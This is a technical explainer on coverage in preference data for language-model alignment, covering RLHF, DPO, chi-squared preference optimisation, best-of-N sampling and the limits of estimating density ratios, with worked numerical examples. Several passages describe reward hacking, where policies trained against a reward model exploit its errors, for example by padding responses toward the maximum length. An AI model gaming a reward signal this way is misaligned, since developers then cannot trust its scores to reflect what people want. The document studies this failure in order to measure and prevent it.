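# Measuring How Well Preference Data Cover a Candidate Language Model Policy

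## Preference data and responses the data do not contain

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person or an AI judge preferred. Developers use these datasets to adjust large language models after their initial training, so that the models answer in ways people like. The comparisons provide direct evidence about the responses in the dataset and some indirect evidence about similar responses. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the responses a particular model would write. If the model's responses differ from those in the dataset in length, style or content, the dataset is a weak basis for predicting what people would think of them. Learning theory has several definitions of coverage, but there is no standard procedure for applying them to text.

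### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Theorists usually treat the whole response as a single action, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) does. This is reasonable because the only thing that changes from one token to the next is the text the model has just added. The task is then a contextual bandit, in which the learner receives a prompt, picks one response from a finite but extremely large set, and gets a reward. Each prompt is unrelated to the one before. The model is a policy, written pi(y|x), which gives the probability of response y given prompt x.

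*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a real preference pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, not how strong the preference was or the reasons for it.

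To get from choices to numbers, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of preferring y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser) depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = sigma( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so we can infer only differences in reward from comparisons.

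A reward model is an estimate of r. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they then train the policy to raise that number, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy pi_ref, the fixed model from which preference training starts. The quantity to maximise is

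average of r(x,y) over responses drawn from pi − beta × KL(pi || pi_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) over responses sampled from pi, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as pi shifts its probability onto responses that pi_ref rarely produces. Beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes this shift. The usual algorithm for optimizing this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in small steps.

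Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to pi_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/beta ). Solving that for the reward gives beta × log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a loss on the policy alone. For each pair it is

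−log sigma( beta × log( pi(y_w|x)/pi_ref(y_w|x) ) − beta × log( pi(y_l|x)/pi_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The log-ratio multiplied by beta therefore works as an implicit reward model, in contrast to the explicit kind with its own output layer.

### Who wrote the responses

None of these formulas includes the distribution that the two responses were sampled from, which we call the data distribution, mu(y|x). In the textbook pipeline, developers sample two responses per prompt from the model that preference training will start from and ask people to choose between them, so mu is the same as pi_ref. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) follows this pipeline.

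Public datasets are often messier. UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built and released, contains 63,967 prompts from six earlier datasets. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard through several sizes of Llama 2 chat model to the much weaker Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. They also put a randomly chosen principle into each model's instructions, to vary its behaviour further. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores yield about 340,000 pairs. So mu for UltraFeedback is a mixture over 17 models and many hidden instructions, and a developer who trains on it today will almost certainly start from a model outside the pool. In other datasets people wrote some of the responses, and a human writer has no probability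 function that anyone could query. (Unknown samplers of this sort need estimation methods of their own.)

The basic measure of mismatch is the density ratio,

w(x,y) = pi(y|x) / mu(y|x),

where pi is now the candidate policy, the one whose coverage is in question. A ratio of 1 means that the candidate and the data source are equally likely to produce the response. A ratio of 1,000 means that a response which the candidate writes once in a hundred attempts would turn up once in a hundred thousand draws from the data source. High ratios on responses the candidate actually writes are the sign of poor coverage. High probability under mu for responses the candidate never writes does no harm beyond wasted labels. The various coverage coefficients are different ways of boiling w down to one number.

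The KL penalty in RLHF uses a similar ratio, but with pi_ref in the denominator. It keeps a policy close to the data only to the extent that pi_ref resembles whatever wrote the data. With UltraFeedback, a policy can be very close to pi_ref and still be far from every model in the pool that wrote the responses.

### What goes wrong away from the data

A reward model is fitted to preference data, and training then moves the policy away from the responses in those data. Ackermann and colleagues show the effect of this shift in a toy problem with a single prompt, where each response is a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the starting policy well. As training shifted the policy, the reward model's accuracy fell, and the true reward first improved and then got worse. Refitting the reward model on the original pairs,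 weighted by density ratio to resemble the current policy's output, restored its accuracy near that output and let training continue.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested this on summarisation, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons against reference summaries, and their full method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the reference point of the KL penalty to a more recent policy gave a win rate of 67.5%, so much of the gain did not come from changing the reward model. The figures also come from single training runs of a one-billion-parameter model, so the toy problem is clearer evidence.

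Response length is a more familiar example. Cui and colleagues report an average response length of 36.6 tokens in OpenAI's summarisation comparisons and 305.3 in UltraFeedback. Suppose a reward model is fitted only to the summaries, and the candidate policy writes answers of 300 tokens. If the data source has a 5% chance of stopping at each token after the fortieth, it reaches 300 tokens about once in 620,000 tries, so length alone makes the density ratio enormous. Suppose also that the longer summary usually won because it left out less. The rule "longer is better" then fits the data, and no pair shows a long answer losing because of padding. Training a policy against this reward model will therefore favour longer answers, even padded ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes the general tendency of reward models to favour long responses to spurious correlations in their training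 data. In experiments for *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO drove responses towards the maximum length the model could generate, while a KL penalty kept them shorter.

Reward models can sometimes handle response lengths that were rare in their training data. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) split 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length, trained reward models on each group, and tested them on responses averaging around 3,000 tokens. The models that output a number did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, but those that write their verdict as text did better after training on longer responses. This is only partly reassuring, because the test responses came from existing models, none of which had been trained to raise the score of the reward model under test. A policy in RLHF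 is trained to raise that score, so it will produce responses that the reward model scores too highly and that a benchmark would contain only by chance.

The effect of a gap in the data also depends on the kind of reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the accuracy of the implicit models fell to about 2%. Both kinds had the same training data and saw the same unfamiliar wordings, so no density ratio could have distinguished the two outcomes. The difference was smaller on UltraFeedback, where the explicit models' accuracy fell from 75.2% on held-out pairs to 66.5% on paraphrased or translated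 responses and 62.1% on mathematics and code. The implicit models' accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.2% on the paraphrased or translated responses but rose to 72.0% on mathematics and code, so accuracy on a new test set reflects how hard the test is as well as how far it lies from the training data.

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it does not prevent the policy from shifting probability to responses that no pair contains. RLHF penalizes this shift during training because it computes its KL penalty on samples from the current policy. Song and colleagues prove that when the data cover only part of the response space, a DPO-trained policy can have infinite KL divergence from its reference policy.

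### Noise, size and diversity

Poor coverage is easy to confuse with other defects of a dataset, such as label noise, where responses are present but wrongly ranked. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran a separate reward model over five open datasets and found that in four of them, including UltraFeedback, its ranking matched the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must be the reward model's own error, but a good part probably reflects near-ties and arbitrary choices. More careful labelling would help with label noise, but not with a candidate policy whose responses are missing from the data.

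Collecting more pairs from the same source has limited benefit. Ackermann and colleagues point out that unlimited data from the starting policy yields the reward model that best fits *that policy's responses*. If the true human reward is too complicated for the reward model to represent exactly, the best fit for a later policy is generally a different one, and more of the old data will not produce it. This limit does not apply if the reward model can represent the true reward and mu gives every response some probability. In that case, the amount of data matters a great deal, because it takes a large sample to include enough rare responses. A kind of response that makes up one in 10,000 of UltraFeedback's would appear there about 26 times.

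Coverage relates a dataset to a particular candidate policy, whereas diversity is a property of the dataset alone. A narrow dataset sampled entirely from the candidate covers it perfectly, while a varied dataset such as UltraFeedback may cover it badly. Coverage also does not measure the quality of the responses, so a dataset can cover a mediocre policy very well and contain nothing better for it to learn from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents theory and experiments in which the quality of the preferred responses has the most influence on the result and the quality of the rejected ones matters much less.

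### Missing prompts and missing responses

The density ratio w(x,y) takes the prompt as given, so it can be close to 1 for every prompt in the dataset even when users ask about topics the dataset doesn't cover. The full mismatch is the prompt's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the data, multiplied by w(x,y). Prompt coverage concerns the first factor, and response coverage concerns the second. Gaps in prompt coverage are common. Djuhera and colleagues found that information-seeking questions make up 49% of UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each account for 2–6% of the general datasets they examined.

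In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an English summarisation reward model after translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with foreign prompts, 65.7% with foreign responses and 64.4% with both. Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than translating the prompts, but translation is a mild test of unfamiliar prompts. It doesn't change which summary is better, whereas an unfamiliar prompt can change what counts as a good answer. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates the two shifts in a more natural way. For prompts, it trains on summaries of Reddit posts and tests on summaries of news articles. For responses, it keeps UltraFeedback's prompts but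 has newer Llama 3 models answer them. The implicit reward model did worse than the explicit one under both shifts.

### Who needs the measurement

Someone choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, often has little evidence besides reward-model scores. If the latest checkpoint scores highest and has also moved furthest from the preference data, its higher score may be due to reward-model error. In that case, measuring coverage helps them decide whether to pay for human evaluation.

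Anyone reusing an old preference dataset, or a reward model trained on one, may not know before training whether the data cover the new policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained on a different collection of prompts from the one used in PPO, and dropped most when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models. The paper recommends reusing a good reward model's training recipe rather than the finished model. Only the result about prompts bears directly on coverage, and it does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because switching collections also changes the responses and labels.

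Which new labels to buy depends on what the dataset is missing. If it lacks the candidate's responses, the money should go to comparisons of the candidate's own answers to the existing prompts. If it lacks prompts, someone has to find those first. If it covers both and the reward model is still unreliable, additional labels from other annotators for the existing pairs may be a better purchase.

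## Choosing which coverage quantity to measure

The density ratio has a separate value for each response, but someone comparing two checkpoints wants one number for each policy. Several coverage coefficients summarize the ratios in one number, and they can rank the same policies differently. Each comes from a guarantee about a particular way of training a model or sampling from it, so the right one to measure depends on how the developer plans to train or sample.

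Most of these guarantees put an upper limit on *regret*, the average true reward of some comparison policy minus that of the policy a method returns. The limit typically grows with the square root of the ratio of a coverage coefficient to the number of labels, so quadrupling the coefficient raises this limit as much as discarding three quarters of the labels.

A single prompt with four possible responses is enough to show how the coefficients differ.

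| Response | Data | Candidate A | Ratio for A | Candidate B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50.00 |

Candidate A mostly changes the balance between responses that are common in the data. Half of candidate B's outputs are a single response that the data source produces once in a hundred draws.

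### The maximum ratio

The strictest summary is the largest density ratio over all prompts and responses:

C_max(pi) = maximum over x and y of pi(y|x) / mu(y|x).

This quantity is 2.25 for A and 50 for B. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call it single-policy concentrability and base their analysis on it in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Their learner sees numerical rewards instead of preferences, which makes the role of coverage easier to follow.

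Rashidinejad and colleagues' simplest case has one prompt, and the learner must pick one response using a fixed dataset of rewards. Their method, called pessimism, subtracts a penalty from each response's average reward and picks the response with the highest result. The penalty shrinks as the number of observations of that response grows. Without it, the learner can pick a bad response that was lucky. Suppose the best response always earns 0.5 and makes up over 90% of the data, while many rare responses earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. One of the rare responses has probably appeared only once and earned 1, so it would have a higher average than the best response. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of pessimism is at most of the order of sqrt(C_max/n), where n is the number of samples and C_max is calculated for the policy the learner is meant to match. Once C_max is 2 or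 more, no method can guarantee a better rate.

This guarantee therefore holds even if the data miss most responses, provided they cover one good policy. A learner without pessimism may end up choosing any response, so its guarantee depends on the maximum ratio over *all* policies. One of those policies always gives the rarest response, which makes the coefficient 1 divided by the smallest probability in mu, or 100 in the example. For text, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1500 responses of 300 tokens. At least one of them has a probability of 10^−1500 or less, so the coefficient is at least 10^1500. Restricting the policies to those that training can reach lowers the coefficient, but it is hard to say by how much.

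The ratio has to refer to whole responses. If a candidate makes each of 300 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the data source does, every token looks well covered, yet the ratio for the response is 1.1^300, about 2.6 trillion. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of multiplication matters when people compare complete sequences of actions. In some of their tasks the ratio at each step is at most C while the ratio for a sequence of H steps is C^H. They show that good coverage at each step cannot guarantee low regret, however many comparisons the learner has. When the learner sees a reward at every step, by contrast, step-by-step coverage is enough, as *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. (The gap arises where different sequences pass through the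 same state. In text the state is everything written so far, so the ratio for the last state and token already is the ratio for the whole response.)

### What DPO and online RLHF need

Song and colleagues use the maximum ratio to distinguish DPO from online RLHF, which samples from the current policy during training. They set mu to pi_ref and define two conditions. Global coverage bounds the maximum ratio of every policy by C_glo. Local coverage bounds it by C_loc only for policies within a certain KL divergence of pi_ref, called a KL ball. Since the ball contains only some of the policies, C_loc is never larger than C_glo.

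Suppose the learned reward, which for DPO is the implicit reward, has a mean squared error of s on responses from pi_ref. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's regret is at most of the order of C_glo × sqrt(s), and that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. For online RLHF, the bound is of the order of C_loc × sqrt(s). The radius of the ball is 2R/beta, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

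Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, of which pi_ref produces only the first two. Suppose the DPO policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both. With beta at 0.1, each of the two probabilities is then exp(−0.1) = 0.905 times its optimal value. The optimal values add up to 1, so the remaining 9.5% of the policy's probability must go to the third response. Because pi_ref never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularized objective is minus infinity. The error doesn't change DPO's loss, which depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and that difference is still correct.

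Online RLHF would sample the third response and incur the KL penalty for it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could push RLHF toward that response too, despite the penalty, but developers commonly prevent this by clipping or normalizing scores.

It is debatable how relevant the counterexample is in practice. A language model usually gives every response some probability, so the coverage quantity would be very large instead of infinite. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, also object that the failure relies on events whose probability approaches zero. They construct a more ordinary counterexample with three responses, bounded rewards, and a best response that makes up over half the data. A bad response appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck, which has a 27% chance of happening when the reward gap is 1. DPO then moves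 the policy towards that response. However large the dataset, DPO loses more than 0.15 in reward with probability at least about 10%.

A small KL divergence does not ensure local coverage, because a response that the candidate rarely generates can have a very large ratio and still add little to the KL average. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio can reach exp( KL / pi(y|x) ). For a response that the candidate generates 1% of the time, a KL of 1 nat allows a ratio of more than 10^43.

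The four responses show the same effect on a smaller scale. KL is 0.20 nats for A and 2.35 for B. A third policy, which puts 12% on response 4 and scales down the others in proportion, has the same KL as A but a maximum ratio of 12 instead of 2.25. A policy that always gives response 2 has a much higher KL, 1.39, but a maximum ratio of only 4. Anyone who assumes local coverage therefore has to justify it separately from the KL limit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, where they use local coverage to prove a guarantee for their own online method.

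*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with KL regularization, it can be enough for the data to cover pi_ref. The paper measures success by the regularized objective itself, with rewards between 0 and 1. Any policy that is optimal for some such reward function has a ratio to pi_ref between exp(−1/beta) and exp(1/beta). Even a wrong reward estimate cannot push the policy beyond those limits, so the learner needs no pessimism. However, the number of comparisons in the theorem is proportional to (6/beta) × exp(2/beta + 1), which is about 120 when beta is 1 and about 80 billion when beta is 0.1. The result is therefore reassuring for a policy kept close to pi_ref, but gives little assurance about one that training has moved far from it.

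### The mean ratio and chi-squared preference optimization

The mean ratio averages the density ratio over the candidate's own responses:

C_mean(pi) = average of pi(y|x) / mu(y|x) over responses drawn from pi.

It is 1.44 for A and 27.3 for B. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Some papers define the divergence as half this size, so with their definition it equals 1 plus twice the divergence.

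The mean ratio has a direct connection to reward error. Write err(y) for the amount by which a reward model misjudges response y. The average of |err| over the candidate's responses equals the average of w × |err| over the data distribution, because the density ratio converts one average into the other. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average of |err| under pi ≤ sqrt( C_mean(pi) × average of err² under mu ).

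Suppose the reward model is right about responses 1 to 3 and wrong by 1 about response 4. Its root-mean-square error on the data is only 0.1. The inequality bounds the average error at 0.12 under A and 0.52 under B. The actual averages are 0.01 and 0.50, so the bound is nearly exact for B. With preference data, the same argument applies to errors in the difference between two rewards.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method, chi-squared preference optimization, on this inequality. Its main change to the DPO loss is to replace log z with z + log z, where z = pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x). It also clips the difference between the two responses' terms to a fixed range. Adding z amounts to penalizing the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence. The logarithm has to stay because the derivation requires the policy to keep some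 probability on every response that pi_ref can produce.

With a suitable beta, the method's regret against a comparison policy is at most of the order of sqrt(C_mean/n), multiplied by factors for the size of the policy class and the range of rewards. This is a single-policy guarantee because the bound uses only the comparison policy's C_mean. Zhan and colleagues had already proved a single-policy guarantee for preference data, but their algorithm requires too much computation to run on a language model, while this method is practical. The best beta depends on the C_mean of the policy one hopes to match, and that value is generally unknown. A default beta still gives a guarantee, but with C_mean in place of its square root.

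The guarantee holds because the chi-squared penalty grows faster than the possible reward error. Reward error can raise the score of the policy that training returns by up to sqrt(C_mean × s), where s is again the mean squared error on the data, while the penalty grows in proportion to beta × C_mean. Error minus penalty therefore never exceeds about s/(4 × beta), however far the policy has moved. A KL penalty grows at most like beta × log(C_mean), so the possible error eventually exceeds it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the KL penalty allows a response to become about 22,000 times as likely as under pi_ref, while the mixed penalty allows a factor of roughly 11.

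Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has 1,000 preference pairs and four possible responses. pi_ref gives a safe response with a reward of 0.5 half the time, each of two rare responses 0.05% of the time, and a useless response with a reward of 0 the rest of the time. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. There is a 14% chance that no pair contains either rare response, and the reward model may then assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. In that case, with beta at 0.032, a KL-regularized policy gives the wrong response more than 99.9% of the time, while a policy with the mixed penalty gives it about 0.8% of the time. Raising beta helps the KL-regularized policy, but even at its best setting it loses about 0.03 in reward relative to always giving the safe response, compared with 0.004 for the mixed penalty.

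All of this assumes that the preference data came from pi_ref. Rashidinejad and Tian show that chi-squared preference optimization can fail in the same way as DPO when the data came from another source. Its penalty discourages responses that pi_ref rarely generates, but this doesn't help if pi_ref often generates a response that appears only once in the dataset. They distinguish the mismatch between the trained policy and the data from the mismatch between the initial policy and the data, and propose a method that competes with the best policy the dataset covers.

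### Best-of-N sampling and the coverage profile

Best-of-N sampling improves responses without training by drawing N responses from a model and returning the one that the reward model scores highest. The density ratio now divides a response's probability under a better policy, whose quality one hopes to match, by its probability under the sampled model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret by two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they are

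C_mean/N + sqrt( N × s ),

where s is the reward model's mean squared error on the model's responses to that prompt. The first term is the risk that no draw is good enough. It shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk that some bad draw has a flattering score, and it grows with N. The best compromise gives a regret of about (C_mean × s)^(1/3). If the maximum ratio is also modest, about C_max draws are enough, and the regret is of the order of sqrt( C_max × s ). The second rate improves faster with a better reward model. Cutting s by a factor of 64 divides the first bound by 4 and the second by 8.

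No method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a regret below the order of sqrt(C_mean × s). Best-of-N does not always achieve this bound, even with the ideal N. Huang, Block and colleagues achieve it with an alternative that applies a chi-squared penalty while sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of their alternative held steady.

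If the scores are perfect, for instance because a program checks whether an answer is correct, only the first risk remains. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe it with the coverage profile:

Cov_N(pi) = probability that pi(y|x)/mu(y|x) ≥ N, for a response drawn from pi.

They prove that with a number of draws proportional to N, best-of-N's success rate falls short of the comparison policy's by an amount on the order of Cov_N, and that in the worst case it cannot do better. At N = 10, the profile is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. B produces response 4 half the time, and ten draws from the data source have a 9.6% chance of containing it. That chance rises to 63% with 100 draws and 95% with 300.

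The profile also shows whether a high average comes from many responses or only a few. For B it is 0.8 up to N = 7.5, then 0.5 up to N = 50, and 0 beyond that, so most of B's responses are poorly covered. Another policy could have the same mean ratio because of one response in a thousand. KL has the same weakness because it is the mean of the log-ratio, whereas the profile describes the tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL / (log N − 1) when N is greater than e, but the bound is loose. At N = 10 it gives 0.15 for A, whose true value is 0, and 1.8 for B, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. KL also tends to add up over the tokens of a long response, which makes the bound even looser. Experiments are needed to determine whether the profile predicts results better than KL, and measuring either usually requires probabilities that a dataset does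 not record.

### Coverage of pairs

A preference label compares two responses, and some guarantees require the data to cover both together. Wu and colleagues multiply the density ratios of the two responses and take the maximum. They define mu by the frequencies in the dataset, so the ratio would be infinite for any response missing from the dataset. For text, the sampler's probabilities are the natural replacement for these frequencies.

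When the two responses are independent draws, the mean ratio for the pair is the square of the mean ratio for one response, which gives 2.08 for A and 748 for B. UltraFeedback only approximates this case, since knowing which of its models wrote one response changes the odds of which model wrote the other.

The squared figure is appropriate for predicting which of two responses people would prefer when both come from the candidate. It is too harsh for estimating how much better the candidate is than the data source, because under the Bradley-Terry model each of the candidate's responses can be compared with a response from mu. The response from mu has a ratio of 1, so the mean ratio for B stays at 27.3. The theorems of Song and colleagues compare two policies that may both differ from the data source, so their bounds contain the coverage coefficient itself, not its square root.

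The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences come from a hidden reward. Without one, people may prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering a single comparison policy is then no longer enough for a guarantee.

### Coverage relative to a class of reward functions

Density ratios treat every response as unrelated to every other, but a reward model learns about one response from similar ones. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that takes this into account. Let G be the set of reward functions that the reward model could represent, and for each r in G let err(y) be the true reward of y minus r(y). The coefficient C_G is the largest value, over all r in G, of

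[ average of err(y) under pi − average of err(y) under mu ] / sqrt( average of ( err(y1) − err(y2) )² over pairs in the data ),

or zero if that value is negative. (Zhan and colleagues allow other baselines than mu in the numerator.) The denominator measures how badly r misjudges the comparisons in the dataset. The numerator measures how badly it misjudges the candidate's advantage over the data source. The coefficient is large if some reward function fits the comparisons well and is still wrong about the candidate.

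C_G is at most the square root of the maximum ratio, and it can be far smaller. Suppose responses 2 and 4 contain a worked example, responses 1 and 3 don't, and the reward model only has to learn how much people value the example. Responses with an example make up 26% of the data and 65% of B's output. C_G is then 0.63 for B and 0.40 for A. If G contained every possible reward function, C_G would be sqrt( (C_mean − 1)/2 ), or 3.63 for B and 0.47 for A. If response 4 appeared in the data only once in a million draws, with response 2 making up the difference, B's maximum ratio would rise from 50 to 500,000. C_G would still be 0.63, because response 2 provides all the evidence about worked examples that the reward model needs.

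The guarantee applies to a pessimistic algorithm, which keeps every reward function that fits the labels almost as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the data across those functions. Its regret is at most on the order of C_G × k × sqrt( log(size of G)/n ). The factor k accounts for how little information a lopsided comparison provides. For the Bradley-Terry model, it is about 5 if rewards span a range of 1 and about 150 if they span 5. Zhan and colleagues concede that finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the strict cutoff on fit with a penalty.

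This coefficient can in principle explain why the explicit reward models of Razin and colleagues handled paraphrases that the implicit ones failed on. The two kinds of model generalize differently, so their coefficients can differ even though every density ratio is the same.

The weakness of this measure is that it assumes G contains the true reward. If response 4 has a factual error that people dislike, a reward model that only registers worked examples will overrate it, and a coefficient of 0.63 will make coverage look better than it is. When the reward model is a large neural network, it is also infeasible to search all of G for the worst reward function. The calculation becomes manageable when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, and methods that use text embeddings rely on this.

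### Matching the coefficient to the decision

The mean ratio is the best starting point for comparing checkpoints because it directly limits the average reward error. The coverage profile helps interpret the mean ratio by showing whether a handful of responses or most of them account for its value. KL is convenient for tracking a training run, but a low value is weak evidence of good coverage.

The table's last two columns give the values for candidates A and B. The KL-ball row shows the largest ratio among policies with the same KL as the candidate, and the reward-function row uses the case from the worked example.

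| Decision | Coefficient | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints by how far reward error could mislead on average | Mean ratio | 1.44 | 27.3 |
| Check that no response of one policy is badly covered | Maximum ratio for that policy | 2.25 | 50 |
| Train with DPO on a fixed dataset | Maximum ratio over all policies that training could reach (here, any policy) | 100 | 100 |
| Set the KL limit for online RLHF | Maximum ratio inside the KL ball | 12 | 65 |
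| Track drift during a training run | KL divergence, in nats | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| Choose N for best-of-N sampling with a reliable checker | Coverage profile, here at N = 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predict preferences between two responses from the same candidate | Mean ratio for pairs | 2.08 | 748 |
| Reuse a reward model when its features are known to capture what people value | Coefficient relative to the class of reward functions | 0.40 | 0.63 |

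## Finding out what can be estimated

The four-response example listed every probability, so its coefficients could be calculated directly. For text, a developer has a finite dataset, a candidate model that can generate as many new responses as the budget allows, and perhaps access to the model that generated the data. What the developer can estimate depends mainly on whether they can calculate mu(y|x) and whether they already have the policy whose coverage matters.

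### When the data source's probabilities are unknown

A dataset rarely records mu(y|x) even for its own responses, let alone for the candidate's. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al.) notes that one therefore cannot, in general, estimate KL or the coverage profile. It makes an exception for distillation, where a teacher model wrote the data and its log-probabilities are available. The exception also applies to preference data if the developer can still run the sampler. The developer can then estimate KL by drawing responses from the candidate and averaging the log-ratios.

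Chen and colleagues ask how well a model covers its training data, so their ratio divides mu by the model's probability. In that direction, KL(mu || pi) has an upper bound that needs only the model's own probabilities: the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log pi(y|x) over the dataset's responses. When the candidate is in the numerator, the corresponding bound is the average of −log mu(y|x) over the candidate's responses, which requires the missing probabilities under mu. A low KL(mu || pi) also doesn't show that the data cover the candidate well. If a candidate imitates the data source 95% of the time and otherwise writes things the source almost never produces, its KL(mu || pi) is at most about 0.05 nats, however badly the data cover the other 5%.

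A large sample cannot always make up for the missing probabilities. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that no estimator based on samples works for all pairs of distributions. In an example like theirs, the candidate writes two kinds of response equally often, while the data source writes the first kind either once in a million draws or once in 10^60. A dataset of 10,000 responses will almost certainly contain none of the first kind at either rate, but KL is 6.2 nats at one in a million and 68.4 nats at one in 10^60.

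A known ceiling on the density ratio makes estimation possible in principle. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, derive how many samples from the data source are needed when there are S possible responses and the ceiling is u. Ignoring constants, estimating KL takes about S × u / ln S samples, and estimating the mean ratio takes at least S × u² / ln S. With 1,000 possible responses and a ceiling of 100, that is about 14,000 samples for KL and at least 1.4 million for the mean ratio. There are about 10^1500 possible texts of 300 tokens, so either estimate would need far more samples than anyone could collect.

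An estimator can do better than these results suggest by assuming that similar texts have similar density ratios. Bu and colleagues point out that estimators for continuous data depend on this kind of smoothness, which discrete distributions may not have. Two answers that differ by one word can have very different probabilities under the same model. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) lists estimating coverage with rigorous confidence intervals as an open problem, partly for this reason.

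Samples alone permit only a small lower bound on KL. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a method that makes no assumptions about the data source cannot reliably certify a KL above ln n from n samples, even when the candidate's probabilities are fully known. The proof takes any data source and replaces a fraction 1/n of its output with the candidate's. The altered source produces each of the candidate's responses at least 1/n as often as the candidate does, so KL is at most ln n. But with probability at least 1/4, none of the n draws comes from the candidate, and the dataset looks just like one from the original source. A method that is nearly always right about the altered source must therefore keep its lower bound below ln n for the original as well.

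Even if UltraFeedback's 255,864 responses were independent draws, the limit would be 12.5 nats. The KL for long responses can easily exceed that, because it adds up over tokens. There is no matching upper bound, because a kind of response missing from the data could have an arbitrarily small probability under the source.

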